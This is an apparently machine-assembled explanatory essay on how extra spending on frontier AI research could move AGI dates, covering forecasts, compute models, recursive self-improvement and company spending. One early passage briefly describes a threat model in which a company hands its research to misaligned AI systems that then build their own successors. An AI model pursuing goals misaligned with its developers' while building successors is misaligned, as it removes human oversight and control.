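# How extra investment in frontier AI research affects AGI timelines, and what safety groups should do about it when choosing research topics

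## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A handful of companies are trying to build it, and the much smaller field of AI safety studies how to keep such systems from doing great harm. Spending on AI is already hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If more money brings AGI sooner, safety researchers will have less time than they planned for, and some of their current work may come too late to be useful.

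The case for changing course rests on four claims:

1. Extra money for the most advanced AI research buys more computing power and more researchers.
2. More computing power and more researchers bring AGI forward.
3. Safety research has to be usable before AGI arrives.
4. So safety groups should favour research that pays off early.

Any of these can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own test. The money may go into serving customers instead of research, or it may only raise the price of scarce chips and skilled staff. Researchers with twice the computing power may make far less than twice the progress.

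"Before AGI arrives" is also an imprecise deadline, because safety research could stop being useful before or after that date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, place the danger point before AGI. They fear that a company will hand its research to AI systems whose goals it has failed to align with human ones, and that those systems will then build their own successors. On that view, safety work that arrives between the handover and AGI comes too late. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the date at which AI reaches some level of ability from the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. If that point comes well after AGI, research that finishes a year after AGI may still help.

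Even if the first three claims are true, the advice in the fourth does not automatically follow. A group has to compare how much good its work would do if AGI came early and if it came late, a comparison formalized in a 2015 model. It also has to ask whether others would do the quick work anyway. The same blogger objects equally to plans that need more time than 2027 allows and to plans that would fail, with no fallback, if nothing decisive happens in 2027.

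### What counts as AGI, and what counts as extra

Forecast dates for AGI depend on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. This definition is based on what the systems can do. Other definitions also consider cost, or require that employers have put the systems to work.

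A date for AGI is close to useless without the definition behind it, because different definitions can give dates decades apart. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports a survey of published AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024. The researchers gave 2042 as the year when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 as the year when every occupation would be open to automation. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap between the answers to two questions that sound so similar. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question about the same target can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

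Frontier research is work meant to produce AI systems more capable than any that exist. Building a customer-service tool on top of an existing model does not count, however much it costs. Research compute is the computing power used to train models and run experiments, not to answer users' requests.

Extra investment means spending above what people already expected. Forecasters build expected growth in spending into their dates, so even an enormous new budget gives them no reason to change a forecast if it is as large as they had assumed. The AI Futures Project update of August 2026 includes a small example of extra investment. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, noted that the model's input data dated from the previous December and that he had since come to expect more capital spending on AI. Only the increase in the spending he expected counts as extra.

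### A timeline is a spread of dates

A careful forecaster's timeline is a set of probabilities for different stretches of years. When someone says "my timeline is 2035," 2035 is usually the median, the year by which the probability reaches 50%. In August, Halstead forecast when an AI would be able to take over a company's coding. His model gave 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he found those numbers too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%, leaving 20% for later dates.

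The illustrative figures below divide the future into three periods. They are invented to show the arithmetic and are nobody's forecast.

| AGI arrives | Before the extra money | Every date moves one year earlier | Only late dates move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| 2031–2040 | 40% | 38% | 44% |
| After 2040, or never | 30% | 28% | 26% |

Suppose the 40% in the middle period is spread evenly, with 4% in each year from 2031 to 2040, and 2041 has 2%. Moving every date one year earlier shifts the 4% for 2031 into the early period and the 2% for 2041 into the middle one. The exception is arrival in 2027, which stays there because 2026 is nearly over. The median moves from the end of 2035 to the end of 2034.

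In the last column, the extra money takes effect later. Data centres take time to build, so money committed in 2027 might do little over the next few years and a good deal in the 2030s. Four percentage points then move from the late period to the middle one, and the median moves by only about half a year. Extra money brings AGI forward in both columns, but only the other column gives a safety group a new reason to change how much it prepares for arrival before 2031. For that decision, where the probability moves matters more than how far the median moves.

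### What the money buys

AI companies usually spend the most on chips and the buildings and electricity needed to run them. They use the chips for training runs, in which a model learns from data, and for experiments, the many smaller runs in which researchers test a method before using it in a large run. Companies also pay salaries and buy data, including licensed text, work by human graders, and practice tasks on which a model can learn by trial and error.

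Better chips and more of them increase training compute, while researchers find ways to get the same ability from less compute. Forecasters combine the two as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. For example, four times the compute, used three times as efficiently, makes twelve times the effective compute.

Spending on products is separate from spending on research. A company that serves millions of users needs vast numbers of chips to answer their requests, plus sales staff, support and advertising, and none of this trains a better model. So a company's total budget overstates what it spends on research, possibly by a lot. The two kinds of spending are still connected, since revenue from users can pay for the next training run and many chips can do either job. Running AI assistants for a company's own researchers counts as research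 spending, although from the outside it looks like serving customers.

### Who does the choosing

Here, "safety group" means any team that works to reduce harm from advanced AI or pays others to do so. Different kinds of safety groups can make different decisions.

A nonprofit picks its own topics and hires its own staff, but it often needs a company's permission to see important evidence. For example, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR chose the question and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at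 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

Academic teams have the most freedom to choose their topics but perhaps the least control over speed, because a doctoral project or grant commits people for years. A safety team inside an AI company can study unreleased models and put results to use quickly, but it usually doesn't set the company's budget or release dates. Government institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, answer to ministers and can feed their findings into policy. Funders, such as the US National Science Foundation or private philanthropies, decide which groups grow but don't do the research themselves. Unlike most research teams, they can choose whether to spend their money now or save it for later.

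Hardly any of these groups can change how much money goes into frontier research, so they have to take the pace largely as given and decide how to respond.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Published AGI forecasts differ by decades, and the early ones became much earlier in November 2026 because of an assessment METR published on the 5th. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR's central estimate that scores on Anthropic's in-house index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. So the biggest recent change in forecasts did not start with news about spending. The role of money is still an open question, because the AI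 systems that now help with the research run on purchased chips.

Lifland and colleagues responded five days later. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which they define as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is closer to AGI as defined above, will arrive before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the Superhuman AI Researcher soonest among them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

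These dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a forecast of what will actually happen should be later. They also follow a failure of the group's own model, which, even with Kokotajlo's settings, had put less than 4% on an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one METR's figures imply. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) had already pointed out in February that changing a single parameter in the group's model could move its date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The forecasters have since added other ways of estimating that date, partly because of this sensitivity.

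Some people who take METR's assessment seriously don't go as far. The blogger thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the forecasts rely too heavily on tidy test problems. He reads internal data from OpenAI and Google as showing that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap widened at OpenAI between June and October. He uses little data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable detail, so he and METR are partly describing different companies.

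*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives far later dates. It defines AGI strictly, as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a median year of 2047 under the same assumption. Newspapers tend to report these dates without the assumption. A crude way to remove it is to multiply the experts' median 80% by their median conditional chances, which gives about a 20% overall chance by 2039 and a 50%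 chance by some year between 2050 and 2065.

The panel answered in April and May, half a year before METR's assessment, and there is some reason to think it underestimates the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the last eighteen months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, experts less so, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. One of those leaders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, said five to ten years in December 2025 but now gives 2028 or 2029 for human-level AI, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has also admitted that some of his urgent language is meant to get governments and the public to pay attention.

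Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from its users, are much closer to the early end. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, report that estimates for the site's "weak" and "strong" versions of AGI had fallen from about fifty years away to about five, even for versions that require skill with robots. Counted from 2025, that means around 2030. The illustrative figure of 30% by the end of 2030 has little support beyond falling between the AI Futures Project's numbers and the expert panel's.

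A safety group can't learn from any of these dates how extra money would change them. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions of this kind, including how projected dates change under different levels of investment. The AI Futures Project's model comes fairly close to doing this. Since August it has explicitly simulated the training of the leading AI model, partly so that the project can estimate the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. In principle, the same calculation could be run with more computing power.

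## How to estimate the shift in date from extra money

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how much later AI milestones would come if companies' computing power grew more slowly. With the same equations, a short calculation gives how many days earlier those milestones would come if companies had more computing power.

The model predicts an AI system's time horizon, not the date of AGI. A system with a one-hour time horizon succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%, on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Anyone who wants an AGI date from the model has to pick a time horizon long enough to stand in for AGI, and there is no agreed choice. However, the main rule below gives the same shift in date whichever time horizon they pick.

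### From compute to time horizon

The first equation links time horizon to effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is the function that maps effective compute to time horizon. The only assumption about F at this stage is that it is smooth.

The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

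dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which efficiency rises, ∝ means "is proportional to", and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ determines how much that speed rises when E increases. If λ is 1, doubling E doubles the speed. If λ is lower, the speed rises by less because some experiments duplicate others. The exponent β captures how ideas get harder to find. The higher β is, the faster E has to grow to keep efficiency improving at the same percentage rate.

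This equation leaves out researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments, not labour, limits the pace of research. They find this plausible but say they chose it mainly to keep the mathematics simple. Under this assumption, AI systems can't speed up progress by doing research themselves.

Now suppose experimental compute grows at a steady rate. Whenever experiments outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas, efficiency grows faster, and whenever the difficulty outpaces the experiments, it grows more slowly. It settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. The authors calculate that half of any gap closes within months, because compute is growing so quickly. If training and experiments keep their shares of research compute, the two equations combine into one:

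growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Growth is measured on a log scale, so compute that quadruples every year grows twice as fast as compute that doubles every year.

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months and research compute grew at a roughly constant rate. Within the model, both can be true only if γ was constant over that period, though it could in principle change as systems improve. If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

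Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI's λ/β. With those values, a company that trains with ten times the compute and unchanged algorithms gets a time horizon 2.8 times as long. If it also runs ten times the experiments and waits for the better algorithms they produce, its time horizon is nearly eight times as long.

### How far to trust it

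Testing the first equation requires AI models that share their algorithms but differ in compute. The paper uses two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with models of several sizes. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for each family, all with the same slope. The paper estimates most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and measures Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. Across 30 data points, the shared-slope R² was 0.906, where 1 would mean that every point lay on its family's line and all the lines had the same slope.

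The lines flattened somewhat at the top, probably in part because Meta trained its small, medium and large versions on the same body of text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. The paper therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have produced an equally good model, according to a standard formula. This raised the R² to 0.949, but some flattening remained.

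They do not consider this test decisive. It covers only two families, and any other theory with a constant γ would pass. It also does not bear on the second equation, in which more experimental compute makes algorithms improve faster. With λ/β near 1, that equation supplies about half of the effect of extra compute. They do infer algorithmic progress of about 3.5 times a year, which agrees with earlier work, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37 times a year, so agreement was easy to achieve.

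Time horizon is a rough measure too. METR (2026) cautioned that top engineers at AI companies would have been faster than the skilled professionals who set its human baselines. Averaging the baseline times differently would raise them by about 25%. Errors like these matter less for estimating a shift in date than for forecasting the date itself, because an error that lengthens every task by the same percentage doesn't change the growth rate. A more serious limitation is that a company can't hand AI every task shorter than the time horizon, since some tasks are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more.

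The model is harder to reconcile with METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. So progress at one leading company seems not to have been strictly proportional to compute, at least for the past year. The model still describes what compute contributes when AI does little of the research.

### What slower growth would do

To see what a slowdown would mean, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In these forecasts, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that growth would stay at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030.

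Under this projection, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 under the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because a larger share of the progress toward them happens after 2028, at the slower pace.

The delays grow if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. Letting γ fall as compute rises lengthens the delay for a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability from two years to seven. The authors call the whole scenario primarily illustrative, and it depends on one company's plans from 2025. It still shows that a lasting change in the growth rate of compute can move milestones by years.

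### A rule for permanent increases

Suppose research compute grows by a factor of G every year, and new money then permanently raises it to (1 + x) times what it would have been, where x is 0.1 for a 10% increase. Assume training and experiments share the increase equally.

Ordinary growth would have produced the same increase after a while. It takes s years, where G^s = 1 + x, and solving for s gives

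s = ln(1 + x) / ln(G)

So the extra money puts research s years further along the path it was already on. Once algorithms have had time to benefit from the extra experiments, every later milestone arrives s years sooner. The rule doesn't contain γ, λ or β, so their values aren't needed. Doubling compute, for example, brings the date forward by exactly the time compute would have taken to double anyway.

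| Growth of research compute per year | Shift from 10% more | Shift from twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 22 days | 157 days |
| 2.5 times | 38 days | 276 days |
| 1.4 times | 103 days | about 2 years |

Growth of five times a year is about the recent rate for training compute in the most compute-intensive models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives about four times a year for the largest training runs over the past decade. It attributes this growth to hardware spending, which grew about 2.5 times a year, and to better chips, which delivered about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year. The middle row of the table therefore shows growth if spending kept rising at its old rate but chips stopped improving. The bottom row shows slightly less growth than better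 chips alone would provide on a flat budget.

Genewein and colleagues also estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. That is the right figure for G if all the new money goes into larger training runs, in which case 10% more training compute would move the date by only about 15 days. The figure is too high if the money also pays for experiments, because part of the tenfold growth comes from algorithmic progress that those experiments help to produce.

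In the table, extra money has little effect on dates while compute is growing fast. One column of the earlier illustrative table brings every date forward by a year. To achieve that, a company would need to keep its research compute permanently at G times the expected level. That means five times as much at today's pace of growth, or 40% more if growth slowed to 1.4 times a year.

The same proportional rise moves the date further when growth is slow, because ordinary growth would take longer to make up the difference. If OpenAI's projection is roughly right for the industry, compute will grow quickly for the next year or two and slowly after that. A permanent 10% increase would then bring AGI forward by about three weeks if it would otherwise arrive in 2028, but could bring it forward by three months or more if it would otherwise arrive in the late 2030s. The last column of the illustrative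 table shows the same pattern, with extra money mostly moving the late dates.

In the illustrative figures, AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 4% chance of arriving in 2031. Moving the forecast 38 days earlier shifts about a tenth of that 4% into 2030, which raises the first figure to 30.4%. Doubling research compute at the same growth rate would raise it to 33%. A safety group that knew only that research budgets had risen by 10% would have little reason to drop a project.

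A fixed annual sum, however, becomes a smaller proportional increase as the research budget grows. Ten billion dollars a year adds 10% to a budget of $100 billion, but only 4% once that budget has grown to $250 billion. Keeping research compute 10% above its expected path therefore requires more extra money each year.

### A burst, a higher level and faster growth

The size of the shift depends greatly on how long the extra money will last, which news about AI spending rarely makes clear. A burst raises compute for one year, and then compute returns to its old path. A lasting increase keeps compute at a higher level, as in the rule above. Faster growth widens the gap between the new path and the old one every year.

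The comparison below starts with 10% extra in each case and assumes that research compute would otherwise grow by a factor of 2.5 each year. It also sets λ and β to 1, which keeps their ratio close to the estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI. Algorithmic efficiency is then proportional to all the experimental compute that researchers have ever used. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, uses the same equation to derive the general form of this result, in which the level of the technology depends on cumulative research.

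| Extra compute | Shift if AGI was 3 years away | Shift if AGI was 10 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Burst: 10% more for one year | 2 days | about 5 minutes |
| Higher level: 10% more from now on | 37 days | 38 days |
| Faster growth: 2.75 times a year instead of 2.5 | 87 days | 326 days |

The burst's effect fades because later experiments far outnumber the extra ones. At this growth rate, 60% of all experiments run by the end of the first year take place in that year, so running 10% more that year adds 6% to the total. Two years later, the extra experiments make up less than 1% of the total, and training compute has returned to normal. The result would be different if AGI arrived during the burst, while the company still had the extra compute for training. A single large purchase of chips falls between a burst and a higher level of compute, because the chips keep running for several years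 after the company buys them.

*thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong discussion, contains a likely example of a change in level. In recent years, AI companies rapidly increased the compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks that a program can check, until it nearly matched the compute for initial training on text. This catch-up may explain part of the recent acceleration in time horizons, but it can happen only once. If it ends soon, it will bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year in total.

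Faster growth shifts the date the most because the difference compounds. Growth of 2.75 times a year puts compute 33% above the old path after three years and 159% above it after ten. Much of the larger shift comes from spending far more money, so the table doesn't show that each dollar has a larger effect when spending grows this way. Because lasting growth matters most, forecasters should look for signs that budgets will keep growing faster, such as contracts for data centres that open years from now. A single record-breaking funding round is weaker evidence. Shortages of chips and power may also prevent even a lasting increase in spending from turning into compute.

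When compute grows slowly, algorithms also take longer to catch up with higher spending. If compute grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, then with the same simplified equation, AGI that was two years away would come about 76 days sooner rather than the full 103 days.

### If researchers do not grow with compute

The rule assumes that extra money increases everything research needs. But it is often easier to buy chips than to hire experienced researchers, so Whitfill and colleagues added human labour to their model in an appendix. There, algorithmic progress depends on both experiments and researchers, with a weight of about two thirds on researchers. They assumed that OpenAI's staff grows by a factor of 1.6 a year.

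Giving labour a large weight changed the result less than one might expect. Halving the growth of compute while hiring continued as before cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model. The difference is small because labour affects ability only through algorithms, while training compute raises it directly.

The appendix can also be used to estimate the effect of a permanent 10% increase in compute with no extra researchers. Using its figures, the date moves by 19 days if compute grows fivefold a year, 30 days if it grows 2.5-fold and 62 days if it grows 1.4-fold. The difference from the original rule is largest when compute grows slowly, because steady hiring then accounts for more of the progress that would have happened without the extra compute. If compute grows slowly because money is short, hiring will probably slow too, which would put the true figure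 closer to the 103 days that the original rule gives for 1.4-fold growth.

### Money that a forecast already contains

The proportion x has to be measured against the spending a forecast assumed, not last year's spending. Suppose a forecaster expects research compute to grow 2.5 times next year, and companies then announce plans that would grow it 2.75 times. The extra is 10%, and the date moves by 38 days if the higher level lasts. Counting the whole increase as extra would move the date by thirteen months.

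The same budget can count as extra money in one forecast but not in another. A forecaster who extends the trend in time horizons implicitly assumes that compute will keep growing as it did from 2018 to 2025. If OpenAI found the money to stay on that path after 2028, this forecaster should keep the same date. A forecaster who had used OpenAI's slower projection should move the date earlier, by several years for the hardest milestones.

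People also sometimes count the same money twice by estimating a shift from extra compute and then adding another because more experiments will produce better algorithms. The rule already includes those better algorithms, so the second shift should be left out.

### When AI does part of the research

So far AI systems have been a product of research but have not done the research themselves. Whitfill and colleagues say their model holds only while compute is the bottleneck, or until AI progress can accelerate without more compute. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model was an early attempt to include AI's contribution to research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) describes that model as covering spending on compute, research into better chips and the partial automation of research by AI.

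Extra money affects the date in more ways in a model like that. It can speed up chip research, which raises G and so belongs under faster growth. It also brings forward the first AI systems that can do a useful share of the research, and those systems then help to build the next ones. How much this adds depends on how much better AI speeds up research and how much that faster research improves AI.

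In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine whether AI progress could keep accelerating with fixed numbers of researchers and fixed compute. It could if each improvement in algorithms made AI more capable, which sped up research enough to produce another improvement at least as large. They estimate that this would happen if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive.

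For comparison, the paper looks at the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported becoming four times as productive with recent models. If all of that gain came from the 16-point rise, each point added about 9%, so the loop is not yet self-sustaining. The paper says the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But 9% is an average, and the paper says recent points probably added more than early ones. The paper also came out before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which attributed most of the acceleration there to AI.

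Even in a loop at 60% of the threshold, a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of about 2.5%. Extra money doesn't move the date 2.5 times as far, though, because the loop multiplies progress from ordinary growth in compute by the same factor. A permanent 10% increase in compute still saves the time compute would have taken to grow by 10% anyway, so the table of days still applies once the loop has had time to take full effect. The loop makes AGI arrive earlier even without the extra money, so those days are subtracted from an earlier date.

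The loop weakens the objection about hiring, because a company that can't find more people can use extra compute to run more copies of its models as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. As AI takes over more of the work, the effect of buying chips alone should move from 19 days back towards 22 days at the current pace of growth, and from 62 days back towards 103 days if growth is slow.

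Cunningham and colleagues also describe an economic loop. More capable AI earns more revenue or attracts more investment, which pays for more compute, which makes AI more capable again. If this loop is strong, a permanent 10% increase in spending attracts further money and starts to look like faster growth, the most powerful of the cases above. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated how strong it is. AI companies pay for most of their spending with outside investment, so the loop's strength depends heavily on how investors react to each new AI model. A forecaster whose forecast already includes this reaction should count only the first round of new money as extra.

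Assumptions about how much AI will speed up AI research can change a forecast far more than a 10% budget increase does. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A significant part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before fully automating it.

### After AI can do all of the research

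Davidson and Houlden, writing for the research organisation Forethought, start from the point when AI research is fully automated. They assume that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and that its compute then stays constant. Their central estimate is that software progress would immediately become eight times as fast as in recent years, with a range of 2 to 32 times.

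The pace of progress then depends on r, the number of times software doubles in quality when the total thinking that has gone into it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement supplies more than enough extra AI labour for the next, and slows down if r is below 1. The paper's range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

They reached the median by adjusting an initial estimate of 1.4, which came from data on image-recognition software. They doubled this because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run, then raised it to 4 to include improvements that developers make after initial training. They lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer grow, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer be finding new algorithms for ever larger hardware. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 because returns tend to get worse over time. They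 acknowledge that several of these steps are guesses, and a modest error in any of them could push the median below 1.

Under the paper's central assumptions about labour, even the median r of 1.2 would not cause a sudden explosion, because each doubling of software would be only about 3% quicker than the one before. An r of 3.6 would make each doubling 14% quicker, while an r of 0.4 would make it 37% slower. r also falls as software approaches its physical limits. The paper still gives a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, largely because of the initial jump in speed.

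If they are right, extra money matters most before full automation. A permanent 10% increase might bring automation forward by 22 or 38 days, and AGI with it. Once automation had begun, 10% more compute for experiments would make software progress only 3 to 5% faster on the paper's median settings, saving about two weeks in a year. Progress would still accelerate on frozen budgets if r were above 1. If r were below 1, progress would slow unless compute kept growing, so spending growth would again have a large effect on the date. Two of the reductions in the estimate of r, from 4 to 3 and then to 1.7, come from holding compute fixed, so companies that kept expanding their compute would get better returns than the median estimate.

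In Tadepalli's model, the chance that progress could accelerate without more compute is close to even, with progress becoming self-sustaining in 49% of simulations. For this to happen, AI has to become capable of a larger share of research tasks and also do more work with each chip. Otherwise, progress is held back either by a fixed stock of chips that has to cover ever more tasks or by the people who still have to do some of the work. On recent trends, the growth in AI's range of abilities comfortably meets the model's requirement. The gains in efficiency barely do, with a central estimate of 1.07 against a threshold of 1 and a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

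His model leaves out any shortage of compute for training or experiments, which could only make acceleration harder. A better estimate of the rate of efficiency gains would settle the matter soonest. In his simulations, acceleration became self-sustaining in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten, and AI companies have the data that could narrow the range.

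## What past spending and expert surveys show

At recent growth rates, the calculation above gives a shift of 22 to 38 days for a permanent 10% increase in research compute. Its equations have little direct support beyond a small test on Llama and Qwen models. Past spending and surveys of AI researchers provide a rough outside check on the result.

### Spending and capability since 2024

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, the four largest operators of data centres, reported about $410 billion of capital spending in 2025, which covers buildings, chips and other long-lasting equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their spending for the third quarter of 2026 at over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. That quarter's spending equals 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. They now plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026,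 nearly three times the 2024 total.

AI models improved steadily over the same period. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a pace of about 16 points a year. METR found a much sharper acceleration at Anthropic, but it used Anthropic's in-house index.

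Spending has multiplied every year while the index has risen by a constant amount, so each additional point has cost more than the last. The model in the previous section predicts these diminishing returns, because in it each doubling of effective compute lengthens the time horizon by the same proportion. Spending grew somewhat faster in 2026 (about 78%) than in 2025 (64%), with little visible effect on the index. This is weak evidence either way, because many of the data centres that companies paid for in 2026 have not yet been used to train a model.

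Compute, staff and algorithms all grew together, so nobody can tell from this record which one caused the progress. Suppose that each year research compute quadruples, research staff grow by a factor of 1.6, and the index rises 15 points. At least two explanations would fit these figures perfectly. If compute alone drives the index, each doubling of compute adds 7.5 points, and 10% more compute would save about 25 days. If staff alone drive it, each doubling of staff adds about 22 points, and extra compute would save no time.

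The spending totals are also a poor measure of research compute. The four companies use their data centres to run search engines, social networks and cloud services for other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the strongest models, are not among the four and rent much of their computing power.

Changes in the companies' spending plans are more useful for estimating extra investment. In January, by Fitzgerald's count, they planned to spend at least $640 billion in 2026. By October, the planned total had risen by roughly 14%. A forecaster who had relied on the January plans could treat this increase as extra investment. If research compute rose by the same 14% and stayed at that level, AGI would arrive 30 to 52 days sooner under the rule from the previous section. The true figure is probably lower, since the 14% applies to one year's purchases and not to the chips the companies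 already owned.

It is unclear how long spending can keep growing this fast. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies generated $498 billion in cash from their operations and spent $496.7 billion of it on capital investment, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on the Turkish site Hisse.net. A year earlier, cash had exceeded investment by $144 billion. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays Financial Times reporting, says Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion and Meta $95 billion by selling securities. If the four largest spenders slow down, newcomers could make up some of the difference. The rocket and AI company SpaceX plans to raise its investment from $88.1 billion this year to $278 billion in 2027, according to the same Finance.ua article.

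### Companies with a tenth of the compute

Developers can spend money to improve a model without making its final training run larger. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. Someone tracking only the largest training runs would have underestimated GPT-5. OpenAI still needed compute for the experiments behind GPT-5's training methods.

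Comparing companies at the same date avoids some of the problem with the spending record, since they can all read much of the same published research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can stay competitive. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

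Epoch AI doubts that a poorer company can compete by finding better algorithms faster than its rivals, because testing algorithms takes a lot of compute. AI companies already spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, and some innovations save more compute at larger scales, which favours companies with more chips. Richer companies can also outbid others for staff. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

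Copying is easier. Within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, which worked through problems step by step before answering, several other companies had released their own, sometimes using several times less training compute. But a copier still needs time to work out the method and then perhaps three months to train a model, while the leaders keep improving theirs. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their models.

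The biggest saving probably comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed to reach broadly similar abilities by several times. But it has limits: on a test of difficult science questions, DeepSeek's R1 model scored 71.5%, while a distilled model with 14 billion parameters scored 59.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

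Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully keep up, although it calls its evidence limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough. It also notes that Chinese models have not fallen far behind on its index. Under the rule from the previous section, a company with a tenth of the compute would be about 1.4 years behind if compute grows fivefold a year, or 2.5 years behind if it grows 2.5-fold. Copying and distillation should shorten that lag.

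The date of AGI depends mostly on how fast the leaders progress, so extra money for a follower may narrow the gap without bringing AGI forward. The leaders also have no stronger model to distil, so a follower's efficiency is little evidence of how well a leader could manage with less money.

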